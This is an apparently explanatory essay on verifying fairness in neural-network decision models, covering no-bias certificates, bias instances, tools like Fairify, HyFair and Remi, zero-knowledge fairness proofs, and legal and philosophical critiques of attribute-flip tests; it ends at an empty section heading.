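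Software usually converts an application form into numbers before the network processes it. The certificate still applies if two forms that differ only in sex become two valid inputs that differ only in sex. It can fail if the software uses sex to work out another attribute.

Suppose an employer hires anyone with more than 3.5 years' experience and ignores sex. This rule has a no-bias certificate for every applicant. Some applicants leave the experience box blank, and the software fills it with the average for their sex, which is four years for men and three for women. If a man and a woman leave the box blank and their forms differ only in sex, the man is hired and the woman is not. The certificate is still true of the rule, but the service as a whole is biased. To cover the service, a verifier would have to treat the preprocessing and the classifier as a single function.

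Rescaling is harmless if the verifier and the software use the same scale. But if a network takes experience in years, from 0 to 5, and the user gives the verifier a range of 0 to 1, the certificate covers only applicants with a year's experience or less.

### Moving the cutoff

A certificate for labels doesn't automatically carry over to a new cutoff, which an employer may raise when there are fewer vacancies. For example, the certificate that Kim and colleagues obtained for interview scores of 4 and 5 assumes a cutoff of 0. If the employer raises the cutoff to 1.5, a woman with an interview score of 4 and five years' experience still passes with an output of 1.6, but the matching man fails with an output of 1.0.

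FairQuant's output limits for these scores are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. The certificate therefore holds for any cutoff below 1.0, and for any above 2.65, where nobody gets the job. The limits are worth storing with the verdict because they show which cutoffs are safe.

Some employers have no fixed cutoff and take the ten highest scorers, so the score an applicant needs changes with every round. Even a small effect of sex on the score can then decide who comes tenth. Ruling this out requires proving that both people in every pair get the same score, as they do when the model doesn't use the protected attribute.

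### Retraining, unexpected inputs and human decisions

Retraining a network, compressing it by storing its weights with fewer digits, or pruning it heuristically changes the weights, so the old certificate no longer applies. The owner has to run the verifier again, which took FairQuant between a fraction of a second and several minutes for the networks it was tested on. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the certified weights file makes it easy to notice when a different model is in use. Guarantees that come from design choices, such as removing the protected attribute or voting over its possible values with a fixed rule for ties, need no new proof.

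A certificate doesn't cover inputs outside its domain. The toy network's certificate for scores of 3 and above doesn't cover an applicant with a score of 2. If the software records a missing interview score as 0, an applicant without a score falls outside the original domain as well. Similarly, if the form adds a third option for sex, a certificate that compared only two values doesn't cover people who choose it. The software can check each input against the declared ranges before it runs the network, and send anyone outside them to a person for a decision. This check takes almost no computation and identifies applicants the certificate doesn't cover.

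When a recruiter can overrule the network, the certificate covers only the network's recommendations. A recruiter who sees the applicants' sex and overturns more rejections of men than of women can make the final decisions biased even if the recommendations were fair, and no proof about the network can rule this out. Hiding the applicants' sex from the recruiter would remove the most direct source of this bias, but names and photographs may still reveal an applicant's sex.

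### Proving a secret model fair

Outsiders can't run a proof checker on a model they aren't allowed to see. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) use such proofs in *FairProof* to let the public verify a neural network's fairness while its weights stay confidential. They designed their own certification method for fully connected networks because the cryptography suits some calculations much better than others. They report that the system is feasible in practice.

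Such a scheme has to tie the proof to the model that makes the decisions. The owner can publish a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the weights that they can't later match to different weights, and then prove that the committed weights pass the fairness test. But a bank could still certify a fair model and run another, so each decision needs its own proof that it came from the committed weights.

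Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) made fairness proofs practical for much larger models with *FairZK*. They prove bounds on a model's fairness using quantities such as the spectral norm, which measures how much a layer can stretch its input, instead of proving that the model was run on many inputs. Their system took 343 seconds to generate a proof for a model with 47 million parameters.

A crude bound on the toy network shows why this is fast. Sex has a weight of 0.5 in h₁ and 0.7 in h₂, and the output multiplies h₁ by 0.2 and h₂ by −1. Sex can therefore change the output by at most 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.8. This calculation uses no applicant data. But the true maximum is 0.6, and neither figure shows whether anyone's label changes, so a bound of this kind is weaker than a no-bias certificate.

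Rounding causes problems here too. FairZK uses fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, whereas most services use floating point. An applicant very close to the cutoff could therefore get one label in the proof and another from the service. *TAO* (2025) describes a way to check that a provider ran a neural network correctly, accepting any result within calculated rounding limits. That is enough for most purposes, but it couldn't settle the case of the man in the toy network example, because it would accept outputs of both 0 and 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

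### Watching live decisions

A run-time monitor checks decisions as a service makes them. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues built monitors that need no access to the model's weights (*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, 2025). For each new input, the monitor searches for past inputs close to it and raises an alarm if any received a different decision.

If the toy employer rejects a man with a score of 1 and three years' experience and later hires a woman with the same record, the monitor flags the pair. It can do this only if both people apply. Gupta and colleagues point out that their property is weaker than a global guarantee because it covers only the inputs that occur. If all 60 kinds of applicant are equally common, 50 applicants have about a 90% chance of including both members of at least one biased pair. In a domain with trillions of possible people, exact matches would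 be very rare.

The monitor can look for near matches instead, but as with relaxed queries, an ordinary decision boundary may explain why two similar people received different decisions. To check such an alarm, someone has to change only the protected attribute and run the whole service again.

The software could also run that test for every applicant, which would catch bias in the model before anyone receives a decision. The test wouldn't catch a biased recruiter, since the recruiter sees only the real application. A monitor that records final decisions could catch that bias. It could also detect bias from preprocessing, rounding or an uncertified new version of the model, none of which a certificate for the original network would cover.

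But its alarms don't identify the cause. If the employer raised the cutoff on Wednesday, a man hired on Monday and a woman rejected on Thursday might have had identical records and scores. Storing the model version and the cutoff with each decision would let an investigator distinguish such cases from bias.

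## What a bias instance shows about a model

A bias instance disproves the claim that the protected attribute never changes the model's decision, even if every other test finds no bias. This holds only if the two inputs still get different labels when run through the deployed software, which may round numbers differently from the verifier.

People who investigate a model usually have further questions, such as whether it treats actual applicants unequally, how many are affected and which group it favours. A single bias instance gives much weaker evidence about these.

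### Whether the pair could describe a real person

For their linear Adult model, John and colleagues print a pair describing a 60-year-old professional who works eight hours a week, with his race changed from White to Other. Such a man could exist, but there can't be many like him. The verifier could still return this pair because every value is within its permitted range.

Because the model is linear, the bias found in this man's rare profile also affects other profiles. Changing White to Other shifts the score by a fixed amount, so the same change flips the label of anyone whose other attributes add up to the same total, and many of those people may have ordinary jobs and hours. The same inference doesn't hold for a neural network, because the effect of race can vary from one profile to the next.

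The pair that Biswas and Rajan print for AC3, one of their Adult networks, is much stranger. They give it as two lists of 13 numbers and describe it as a change of race. But the lists differ in the ninth number, which is sex in the dataset's usual order. They don't print a key to the category codes. If the codes are alphabetical, as a common encoding tool assigns them, part of the record reads as follows:

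| Field | Value | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 89 | 89 years |
| Type of employer | 6 | works without pay |
| Education, as a category | 9 | bachelor's degree |
| Education, as a number | 14 | master's degree |
| Relationship | 0 | husband |
| Sex | 1, then 0 | male, then female |
| Weekly hours | 59 | 59 hours |

This bias instance would describe an 89-year-old who works 59 unpaid hours a week and has two different highest qualifications. The Adult dataset records education twice, as one of 16 categories and as a number from 1 to 16, so only 16 of the 256 combinations make sense. Setting a separate range for each field allows all 256.

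John and colleagues concede that a pair may not be enough for a real investigation. They suggest adding constraints based on knowledge of the subject. Their method can handle such constraints if they are linear, but they report no experiments with them. An auditor might limit ages to 18–70, require at least 20 hours' work a week and tie each education category to its number. A bias instance that meets these conditions is much more worrying. If the solver proves that none exists, the first pair is still valid, but the bias lies outside the narrower domain.

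Such limits should exclude impossible records more readily than unusual ones. Someone who works eight hours a week may be disabled or caring for a relative, and has as much claim to equal treatment as a full-time worker.

### Flipping sex but not "husband"

The relationship field in the Adult dataset can take the value "husband". Changing only the sex in such a record produces a female husband. This combination hardly ever occurs in the training data, so the network's output for it is mostly extrapolation.

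With a 0-or-1 column for each category, one linear constraint removes these records:

husband + female ≤ 1.

Akash and colleagues apply a rule of this kind in HyFair, their tool from *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, and suggest using generative models to propose more realistic alternatives. As noted earlier, the check then ignores husbands altogether.

In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) keep husbands in the comparison with their newer tool, Remi, which changes "husband" to "wife" whenever it changes "male" to "female". The two records then differ in an unprotected attribute as well as sex, so a difference in labels no longer proves that the model uses sex.

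Suppose a lender's model never receives the applicant's sex, but approves husbands and rejects wives. An attribute flip finds no bias instance because there is no sex field to flip. Remi's linked flip, which swaps "husband" and "wife" in the relationship field, finds a violation for every husband and wife. The linked flip is more informative here because the relationship field reveals the applicant's sex. An auditor who uses a linked flip should report its violations separately from ordinary bias instances and list every field that changed.

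### Changing a record is not changing a person

A bias instance does not prove that a rejected woman would have got the job if she had been a man. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticises this kind of reasoning about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that race is a social category whose meaning comes partly from the things a comparison holds fixed, such as schooling or neighbourhood, so a person's race could not be switched while the rest of their life stayed the same.

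Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the argument to machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal models often treat sex as one variable that influences other features. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that some of those features partly constitute what it is to be a man or a woman in a given society. If so, nobody can change sex while keeping those features fixed.

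This is a good objection to the claim about the rejected woman, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that the program's output depends on the recorded value of sex. One field in a record can change while every other field stays fixed, and running the program on both versions is a complete experiment on that field. The narrower claim is enough to contradict a company that says its model ignores sex.

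Using the field is not necessarily wrong. There may be good reason for a medical program to use a patient's sex when it recommends a dose. Kohler-Hausmann argues that calling something discrimination always involves a moral judgement as well as a description, and the two runs provide only the description.

Whether a program has bias instances can depend on what the comparison holds fixed. The hiring program that never receives ethnicity has none under an attribute flip, but Akash and colleagues also tested it with Remi under the assumption that a change of ethnicity moves the applicant's college by five ranks. The program hires anyone from a top-five college and otherwise requires years of experience minus college rank to exceed −5. An applicant with 12 years' experience from the 15th-ranked college scores −3 and is hired, but the same applicant from the 20th-ranked college scores −8 and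 is rejected. Remi found 2,250 such disagreements among 30,000 simulated applicants.

Zero and 2,250 are both correct answers, but to different questions. The answer of 2,250 depends on a causal assumption about ethnicity, to which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection fully applies.

### Size, direction and frequency

In the toy hiring network's first bias instance, a sigmoid would turn the woman's output of 0.12 into a probability of 53% and the man's output of −0.48 into 38%. In other bias instances, the probability may only change from 50.1% to 49.9%, which flips the label but shows only a slight effect at that input.

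The size of the gap also depends on how the solver works. Fairify's solver stops at any pair that meets the conditions, so its gap could be large or small. HyFair's solver maximises the difference between the two scores. If it runs to the end, it finds the largest gap in the domain, which is useful as an upper limit but doesn't show how large a typical gap is.

**Direction.** All six of the toy network's bias instances favour women, which might suggest that being male always lowers the output. It doesn't. For applicants with an interview score of 4 or 5 and no experience, the man's output is 0.1 higher. Raising the employer's cutoff from 0 to 1.65 makes the reversal visible among applicants with a score of 4:

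| Experience | Woman's output | Man's output | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 1.70 | man only |
| 1 year | 1.84 | 1.64 | woman only |

An auditor who found only one of these pairs would get the direction of the bias wrong for the other. This cannot happen with a linear model, because if changing White to Other lowers the score in one pair, the same change lowers it for everyone.

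A single pair doesn't show how common bias is, because a solver can find one whether bias affects one profile in five or one in a trillion. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who said that a hundred examples would make it easier to persuade colleagues to fix a problem, but a hundred pairs from a solver may all be versions of the same case. Akash and colleagues found that Fairify's solver often returned pairs close together. HyFair's pairs came from more varied parts of the domain, often near the edge between fair and unfair regions. Neither collection is a random sample of applicants, so the number of pairs can't be used to estimate how common bias is.

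### Counting the scores one profile can get

HyFair ranks biased profiles by how many different scores they can get. It takes one set of unprotected attributes, tries it with many combinations of protected values and sorts the resulting scores into bands 0.05 wide. A profile whose scores fall into k bands is k-discriminant. For example, scores of 0.12, 0.14, 0.31 and 0.72 fall into three bands, so k is 3.

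The paper calls these score bands distinct outcomes, but different bands can lead to the same label. For example, a profile that receives scores of 0.12 and 0.31 is 2-discriminant, even though both scores lead to rejection at a cutoff of 0.5. There are ten bands on each side of that cutoff, so a k-discriminant profile is guaranteed to receive both labels only when k is 11 or more.

Akash and colleagues compared HyFair with Fairify on AC2, an Adult network for which they count 90 combinations of protected values. HyFair's solver found an average of 18.6 discriminatory profiles per run and took 2.7 seconds to find the first, while Fairify found 0.6 and took 75 seconds. HyFair's looser definition probably explains little of the difference on this network, because the first profile it found had an average k of 15.8, high enough to suggest that most of these first profiles included a changed label.

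A separate four-hour search then looked for the worst profiles using simulated annealing, a random method that favours better candidates but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It found 2,245 discriminatory profiles on average, with a mean k of about 14. An average of only 3.8 reached the maximum k of 19. For a profile with a k of 19, changing only protected attributes can move the score from below 0.10 to at least 0.90.

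This helps a developer decide which cases to examine first, but k measures variety rather than harm. A profile with scores of 0.02 and 0.98 has a k of 2. If sex is the only protected attribute and has two values, k cannot exceed 2, however large the effect. The 90 combinations on AC2 match nine age bands, five races and two sexes, so much of the variety may come from age, which is closely linked to income. A high k also doesn't show which groups get the low scores.

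### HyFair's explanations and repairs

To explain a high k, HyFair generates 5,000 variations on the profile and marks the 5% with the highest k. It trains a decision tree to separate these from the rest, which produces a list of conditions. It then samples profiles that break the conditions and keeps the list only if their k is much lower.

One explanation for AC2 covers people who aren't married to a civilian, work no more than 64 hours a week, have capital gains of at most 11,000, and meet further conditions on employer and country of origin. Many real people could fit this description, so it gives an auditor a group to check.

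Across AC2's explanations, k averaged 11.7 where the conditions held and 2.5 where they didn't, a drop of 9.2. Akash and colleagues compared this with LIME, a tool for explaining single predictions, adapted for the task. Changing the features LIME picked out lowered k by 9.1, but HyFair's conditions covered more of the input space. On most of the other networks, HyFair's conditions also produced the larger drop.

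The same conditions can serve as guardrails, meaning rules that stop the model from deciding certain cases. The researchers also tried retraining on the discriminatory profiles. For AC2, their detailed results were:

| Version | Discriminatory profiles found | Share of search steps that found one | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,245 | 87.7% | 19.0 |
| Guardrails | 955 | 37.6% | 18.2 |
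| Retraining | 1,244 | 48.5% | 20.0 |
| Both | 836 | 37.8% | 19.5 |

(The paper's overview gives slightly better figures for AC2, 769.6 profiles and 36.3%.)

Retraining made discriminatory profiles rarer but the worst ones slightly more severe. On other networks, guardrails cut the number of discriminatory profiles found on AC12 from 1,662 to 7, but the number rose from 1,927 to 2,316 on AC1. Retraining AC8 raised it from 2,072 to 3,089. A developer therefore has to search again after every repair.

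### Describing where the violations are

Remi marks each of many pairs "agree" if its two members have the same label and "disagree" if they have different labels. It then trains a decision tree to find conditions that separate the two groups, and every path through the tree that ends in "disagree" becomes a rule. The name *Fairness Invariants* comes from program verification, where an invariant is a condition that holds throughout a program's run.

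Akash and colleagues first tried this on programs whose logic they knew. One was a simplified rule for predicting reoffending, which they ran on 6,908 people from the COMPAS data. Flipping sex changed the result for 206 of them. Remi covered all 206 with one rule, that the person was under 21 and had no more than three prior offences. Nobody else in the data met the rule, so flipping sex changed the result for everyone who did. John and colleagues had noted that their verifier couldn't find input regions like this one on its own.

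The hiring program was harder to describe. For colleges ranked below fifth, the decision changes when the applicant's years of experience are at most the better of the two ranks but more than that rank minus 5. On a graph of experience against rank, this condition forms a diagonal strip. Remi's trees compare one attribute at a time with a threshold, so they can cover the strip only with many small rectangles. It took 97 rules to cover 98% of the violations, and the best rule covered 13%.

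Remi also uses its rules as guardrails, sending anyone who matches a rule to a human reviewer. This cut the hiring program's violations from 2,250 to 2, but it also sent 2,670 applicants to review whose decisions would not have changed. About one applicant in six would need a human decision. For the COMPAS program, the guardrail removed all 206 violations and sent nobody else to review.

For neural networks, Remi gets its pairs from testing tools. It produced over 400 rules for each of the 12 Adult networks, with around 14 to 19 conditions per rule on average. Each network's rules together covered between 41% and 84% of the known violations. So many rules would be hard to review, but the best one is sometimes short. On AC4, a rule with two conditions covered 58% of the violations.

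The effect of the guardrails is hard to judge. For AC1, Akash and colleagues report these results with three testing tools:

| Source of pairs | Violations before | Violations after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,173 | 4,111 | 43% |
| ExpGA | 26,647 | 4,234 | 84% |
| LIMI | 38,049 | 4,294 | 88% |

They attribute the larger reductions to having more pairs, which should make the rules more precise. But about the same number of violations remained in each run, so the percentages rise mainly because the starting counts do. The 43% is the safer figure to quote. In that run, the guardrail also held back 1,323 people whose pairs agreed.

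Remi's rules cover only regions where a testing tool has already found violations. If the tool finds no pairs, Remi has nothing to learn from. Akash and colleagues describe Remi as a tool for audits and guardrails that doesn't prove global fairness.

### What to record with a pair

An auditor can make a bias instance much more useful by recording a few further facts with it. For the toy network's pair with an interview score of 1 and three years' experience, and the two employers described earlier, the record might be:

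| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Replay | Both full inputs, the model version, outputs of 0.12 and −0.48, and the cutoff of 0 |
| Plausibility | Both records are possible; the number of past applicants with this score and experience |
| Margin | The woman is 0.12 above the cutoff and the man 0.48 below it, a gap of 0.6 |
| Direction | Favours the woman, as do the other five bias instances |
| Prevalence | 20% of all profiles, 8% of the first employer's applicants and 37% of the second's |

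The full inputs should include field names and the meaning of each code. With those, a reader could have checked at once whether Fairify's printed pair differed in race or in sex. The record should also name the tool that found the pair, since some tools look for extreme cases.

For most models, nobody can list every bias instance, so the auditor has to estimate prevalence from a random sample of real applicants. The auditor flips each person's protected attribute, runs the model again and counts the changed labels separately for each direction. If 12 of 1,000 labels change, the rate is about 1.2%, give or take 0.7 percentage points. The pair found by the solver shouldn't count towards this estimate because it wasn't randomly sampled.

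If none of the 1,000 labels change, the solver's pair is still a bias instance, but the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the attribute changes the decision for fewer than about 0.3% of such applicants.

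## What a no-bias certificate shows about fairness and the law

A no-bias certificate proves that, within the declared domain, changing only the protected attribute never changes the label. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) list this condition as one of three popular definitions of fairness and call it anti-classification, a term from legal scholarship.

Computer scientists call this idea fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes. This is a condition on how the program works, whereas a certificate describes its outputs. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes omitting a sensitive variable from being immune to it, and a certificate proves immunity. Removing the attribute is the easiest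 way to make a network immune, but a network that uses an applicant's sex in its intermediate sums is also immune if changing the sex never changes the label.

A no-bias certificate has the same well-known weakness as unawareness, which is that other features often reveal the protected attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this problem "redundant encodings".

### Two lenders

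Suppose a lender approves everyone in zone 1 of a city and nobody in zone 2. There are 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 900 from group A but only 100 from group B live in zone 1. Changing an applicant's group while keeping the address fixed never changes the decision, so the lender has no bias instance. Yet it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Because 90% of the applicants in zone 1 belong to group A, the lender is in effect using address as a proxy for group.

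The rule may even look reasonable. Suppose 5% of people in zone 1 default on loans. In zone 2, two thirds of people have steady incomes and also default 5% of the time, while the other third default 35% of the time, for an average of 15%. If these rates are the same for both groups, the lender's estimates of 5% for zone 1 and 15% for zone 2 are correct on average for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank can discriminate by using coarse information such as neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. They compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole districts. If the lender also approved people with steady incomes in zone 2, it would accept 97% of group A and 70% of group B. Both rules get a certificate, so the certificate can't help anyone choose between them.

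A second lender looks at a feature z that is 1 for half of each group and 0 for the rest. It approves people from group A when z is 1 and people from group B when z is 0.

| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Bias instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve zone 1 only | 90% | 10% | none |
| Approve zone 1, and steady incomes in zone 2 | 97% | 70% | none |
| Approve A if z = 1 and B if z = 0 | 50% | 50% | every pair |

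The second lender would pass any test that compares approval rates. If z is a coin toss, neither group as a whole loses out, although every rejected applicant would have got the loan as a member of the other group. The harm is much worse if z = 1 means that the applicant repaid earlier loans. The lender then picks the good risks from group A and the bad risks from group B, and can later point to group B's defaults as a reason to lend to fewer of its members. An attribute flip immediately detects this practice, which Dwork and colleagues include in a catalogue of discriminatory practices as doing business with the "wrong" subset of a group.

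### Who counts as similar

The same catalogue includes redundant encoding, which Dwork and colleagues describe as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness". In their example, a social network deletes the fields for a user's sex and sexual preference, but this almost certainly doesn't hide that a man is gay, because his friends' profiles can reveal it.

Their own definition can rule out the zone lender, if the metric is right. Suppose a lender approves people in zone 1 with probability p₁ and people in zone 2 with probability p₂, whatever their group. The approval rate is 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₂ for group A and 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₂ for group B, so the gap between the groups is

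0.8(p₁ − p₂).

If people from different zones are at distance d under the metric, p₁ and p₂ can differ by at most d, so the gap can't exceed 0.8d. With d = 0.1, that is 8 percentage points. The attribute flip amounts to setting d = 1, which allows the 80-point gap that the zone lender produces. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that their condition guarantees similar outcomes for two groups if and only if the groups are close together under the metric.

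How much a certificate shows about fairness therefore depends on the metric. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement for some choices of features and metric. The 80-point gap shows that the attribute flip is one of these choices.

In the philosophical critique *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) denies that fairness can be defined as treating similar people similarly. Two of Fleisher's four objections apply directly to certificates. The first is that a system can treat everyone equally badly. A system that rejects every college applicant treats similar people similarly, but capable students can still complain that it is unfair to them. A defender could reply that the system is unjust or wasteful rather than unfair. Fleisher answers that fairness usually requires a decision to be justifiable to the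 person it affects, and that a notion of fairness that permits such a system is of little use for making machine learning more ethical.

The other objection is that measuring similarity first requires a moral judgement about which differences matter. For a certificate, that judgement is the list of protected attributes. Whoever leaves zone off the list has decided that an address is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan, and the proof can't show whether that decision was right. Fleisher's remaining objections don't apply to the attribute flip, because they concern moral values that can't be combined on a single scale and metrics learned from biased human judges.

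Fleisher accepts that treating similar people similarly may be necessary for fairness, but passing an attribute-flip test may not be. In one of Fleisher's examples, a university adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to make up for bias in the test and less access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Dwork and colleagues allow for such adjustments, but an attribute flip would find bias instances in a classifier that used them. Fleisher says that a related method, which requires the same result when sensitive features change, gives up the benefits of being aware of those features.

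Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that disputes like this are really about why groups differ. Suppose a college decides that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from a disadvantaged group by 100 points on average. It could then use a group measure and compare admission rates, or use an individual measure and treat a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from anyone else. If instead the college thinks the gap comes from applicants' free choices, it has no reason to adjust either measure. On this view, individual and group fairness are two ways of expressing the same moral judgement.

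A verifier could check the adjusted comparison too. The constraints would require one applicant's score to be 100 points higher, instead of requiring equal scores. But no model with a cutoff can pass both checks. Let D be the disadvantaged group, O everyone else and f the model's decision. The ordinary certificate gives f(1500, D) = f(1500, O), and the adjusted one gives f(1500, D) = f(1600, O). Together they imply

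f(1500, O) = f(1600, O),

and the same holds at every other score, so 100 extra points could never change anyone's decision. Binns may well be right that the principles don't conflict, but the person who writes the query still has to pick one.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose a different comparison, called counterfactual fairness. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with the effects of group membership changed to match. Features that the protected attribute affects are called its descendants. If segregated housing means that race affects where people live, zone is a descendant of race, and the zone lender fails the test. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model passes if it uses only features that aren't descendants of the protected attribute.

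One of their examples shows how much this differs from flipping an attribute. A car insurer can't observe how aggressively people drive, but aggressive drivers tend to like red cars. Members of a certain racial group also tend to like red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let u be a driver's aggressiveness, s be 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and r = u + s be the driver's taste for red cars. If two drivers both have u = 2, the one outside the group has r = 2 and the one in it has r = 3.

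- **A model that uses only r** charges the second driver more, though both are equally safe. It ignores race, so it gets a no-bias certificate, but it isn't counterfactually fair.
- **A model that uses r − s** recovers u and charges both drivers the same, so it is counterfactually fair. But with r fixed at 3, changing s from 0 to 1 lowers the result from 3 to 2. If the insurer adds a surcharge above 2.5, that is a bias instance.

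The two tests give opposite results for both models. John and colleagues describe the attribute flip as a simplified form of counterfactual fairness. That description is accurate only if none of the model's other inputs is a descendant of the protected attribute.

Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, and people can disagree about what causes what. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) doubt that anyone can say precisely what it means to alter a person's race, an objection close to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's. They add that one prominent causal definition is so strict that an algorithm can often satisfy it only by treating everybody identically, whatever their risk. A later defence, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), accepts that counterfactual fairness inherits all the demands of causal modelling,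 and treats the choice of protected attributes as a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. The attribute flip needs no causal model, but only because it holds every other input fixed, even those the protected attribute helped to produce.

### When ignoring the attribute does harm

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise a different objection, that unawareness can hurt the people it should protect. A woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence than a man with a similar criminal record. A risk score that ignores sex therefore tends to overestimate women's risk, and judges who rely on it may treat women too harshly. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate risk-assessment tools for women and men.

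Chohlas-Wood and colleagues measured the effect in medicine. They used health survey data on 18,000 Americans to predict diabetes from age and body mass index (BMI), with and without race and ethnicity. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Two of their hypothetical patients show what goes wrong without race:

| Patient | Estimate without race | Actual rate for similar patients | Decision without race |
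|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | close to 2% | no screening |
| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | screening |

Both decisions are wrong. Across the survey, the model without race would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients who could expect to lose more than they gain. The model that uses race is more accurate, but it has bias instances because it recommends screening for the 30-year-old Asian patient and not for a White patient of the same age and BMI. A hospital that required a no-bias certificate for race would have to give up the more accurate model.

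Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) go further in a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, concluding that limiting the effect of protected characteristics on decisions typically leads to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have good reasons to leave race out, such as guarding against the belief that racial differences are biologically fixed. The argument also assumes that the data measure the right thing. Laboratory tests show fairly reliably who has diabetes, but arrest records are a much less reliable measure of who has committed a crime. If the labels are biased, a model that uses race to predict them more accurately will also reproduce their bias more accurately.

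### Biased labels

A verifier analyses the trained model, not the labels it learned from. Suppose 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit some offence, but police catch 60% of offenders in one and 20% in the other, so the arrest rates are 6% and 2%. A model trained on arrests will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as three times as risky, although they are no more likely to offend. If the model doesn't use race, it has no bias instance, even if nearly everyone in the first neighbourhood belongs to one racial group. Kusner and colleagues use a similar case to argue that some fairness measures can't correct for unequal policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, since arrests and convictions are usually all that anyone can observe. They mention predicting only violent offences, where arrest records are probably less biased.

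*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, February 2026) examines how much one person's result can depend on a few training labels. The method changes some of these labels, retrains the network and checks whether the person's prediction changes. It chooses labels that are influential according to a simpler linear model and that belong to people whose data activate similar neurons. The researchers can restrict the search to people whose prediction stays the same when their protected attribute is flipped, and to labels of training examples from the same protected group.

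For the three smaller datasets, they changed one label at a time and tried every possibility. For the four larger ones they changed up to 0.1% of the labels and could search only part of the possibilities, so those counts are minimums:

| Dataset | People checked | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 3 |
| Student | 121 | 24 |
| German Credit | 182 | 38 |
| COMPAS | 200 | at least 27 |
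| Default | 200 | at least 18 |
| Bank Marketing | 200 | at least 24 |
| Adult | 200 | at least 44 |

Kim, Mitchell and Wang found that the decision depended on a single training label for about one in five of the German Credit applicants they checked. This doesn't show that the label was wrong, since a network trained on perfectly fair labels could be just as sensitive. They leave it to social scientists to judge which labels are likely to be biased and how many. The experiment does show that a rejection can stay the same when the applicant's protected attribute is changed, yet still depend on one past decision that nobody has checked.

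### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) equates individual unfairness with disparate treatment. Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, propose a measure for each legal idea, which they compute from the exact regions where a network accepts people:

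- **Weighted symmetric difference**, for disparate treatment, adds up the share of each group that would lose its approval if only the group changed. It is 0 for the zone lender and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the lender that uses z.
- **Net preference**, for disparate impact, applies one group's acceptance rule to both groups and compares the approval rates. It is 0.8 for the zone lender and 0 for the lender that uses z.

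A no-bias certificate for the whole domain means the first measure is zero but does not limit the second. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues saw this difference in their experiments. Shuffling the protected attribute's column in the training data did not greatly reduce net preference, but retraining with added records in which that attribute was flipped did.

The match with the law is only approximate. Disparate treatment depends on the decision-maker's reasons. If the lender chose zone 1 to avoid group B, that can be intentional discrimination even though the certificate is still valid. Also, not every bias instance is illegal. Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, has long let statistically sound scoring systems use age, as long as they don't count old age against an applicant. So some of the age bias that verifiers find in credit models might be lawful in the US.

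A certificate proves even less about disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and that the policy was illegal whatever the company's motive. A program that applied this rule would get a no-bias certificate for race, because its decisions would depend only on the diploma. To defend the rule, the company would have had to show that the job required a diploma.

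### The federal retreat from disparate impact

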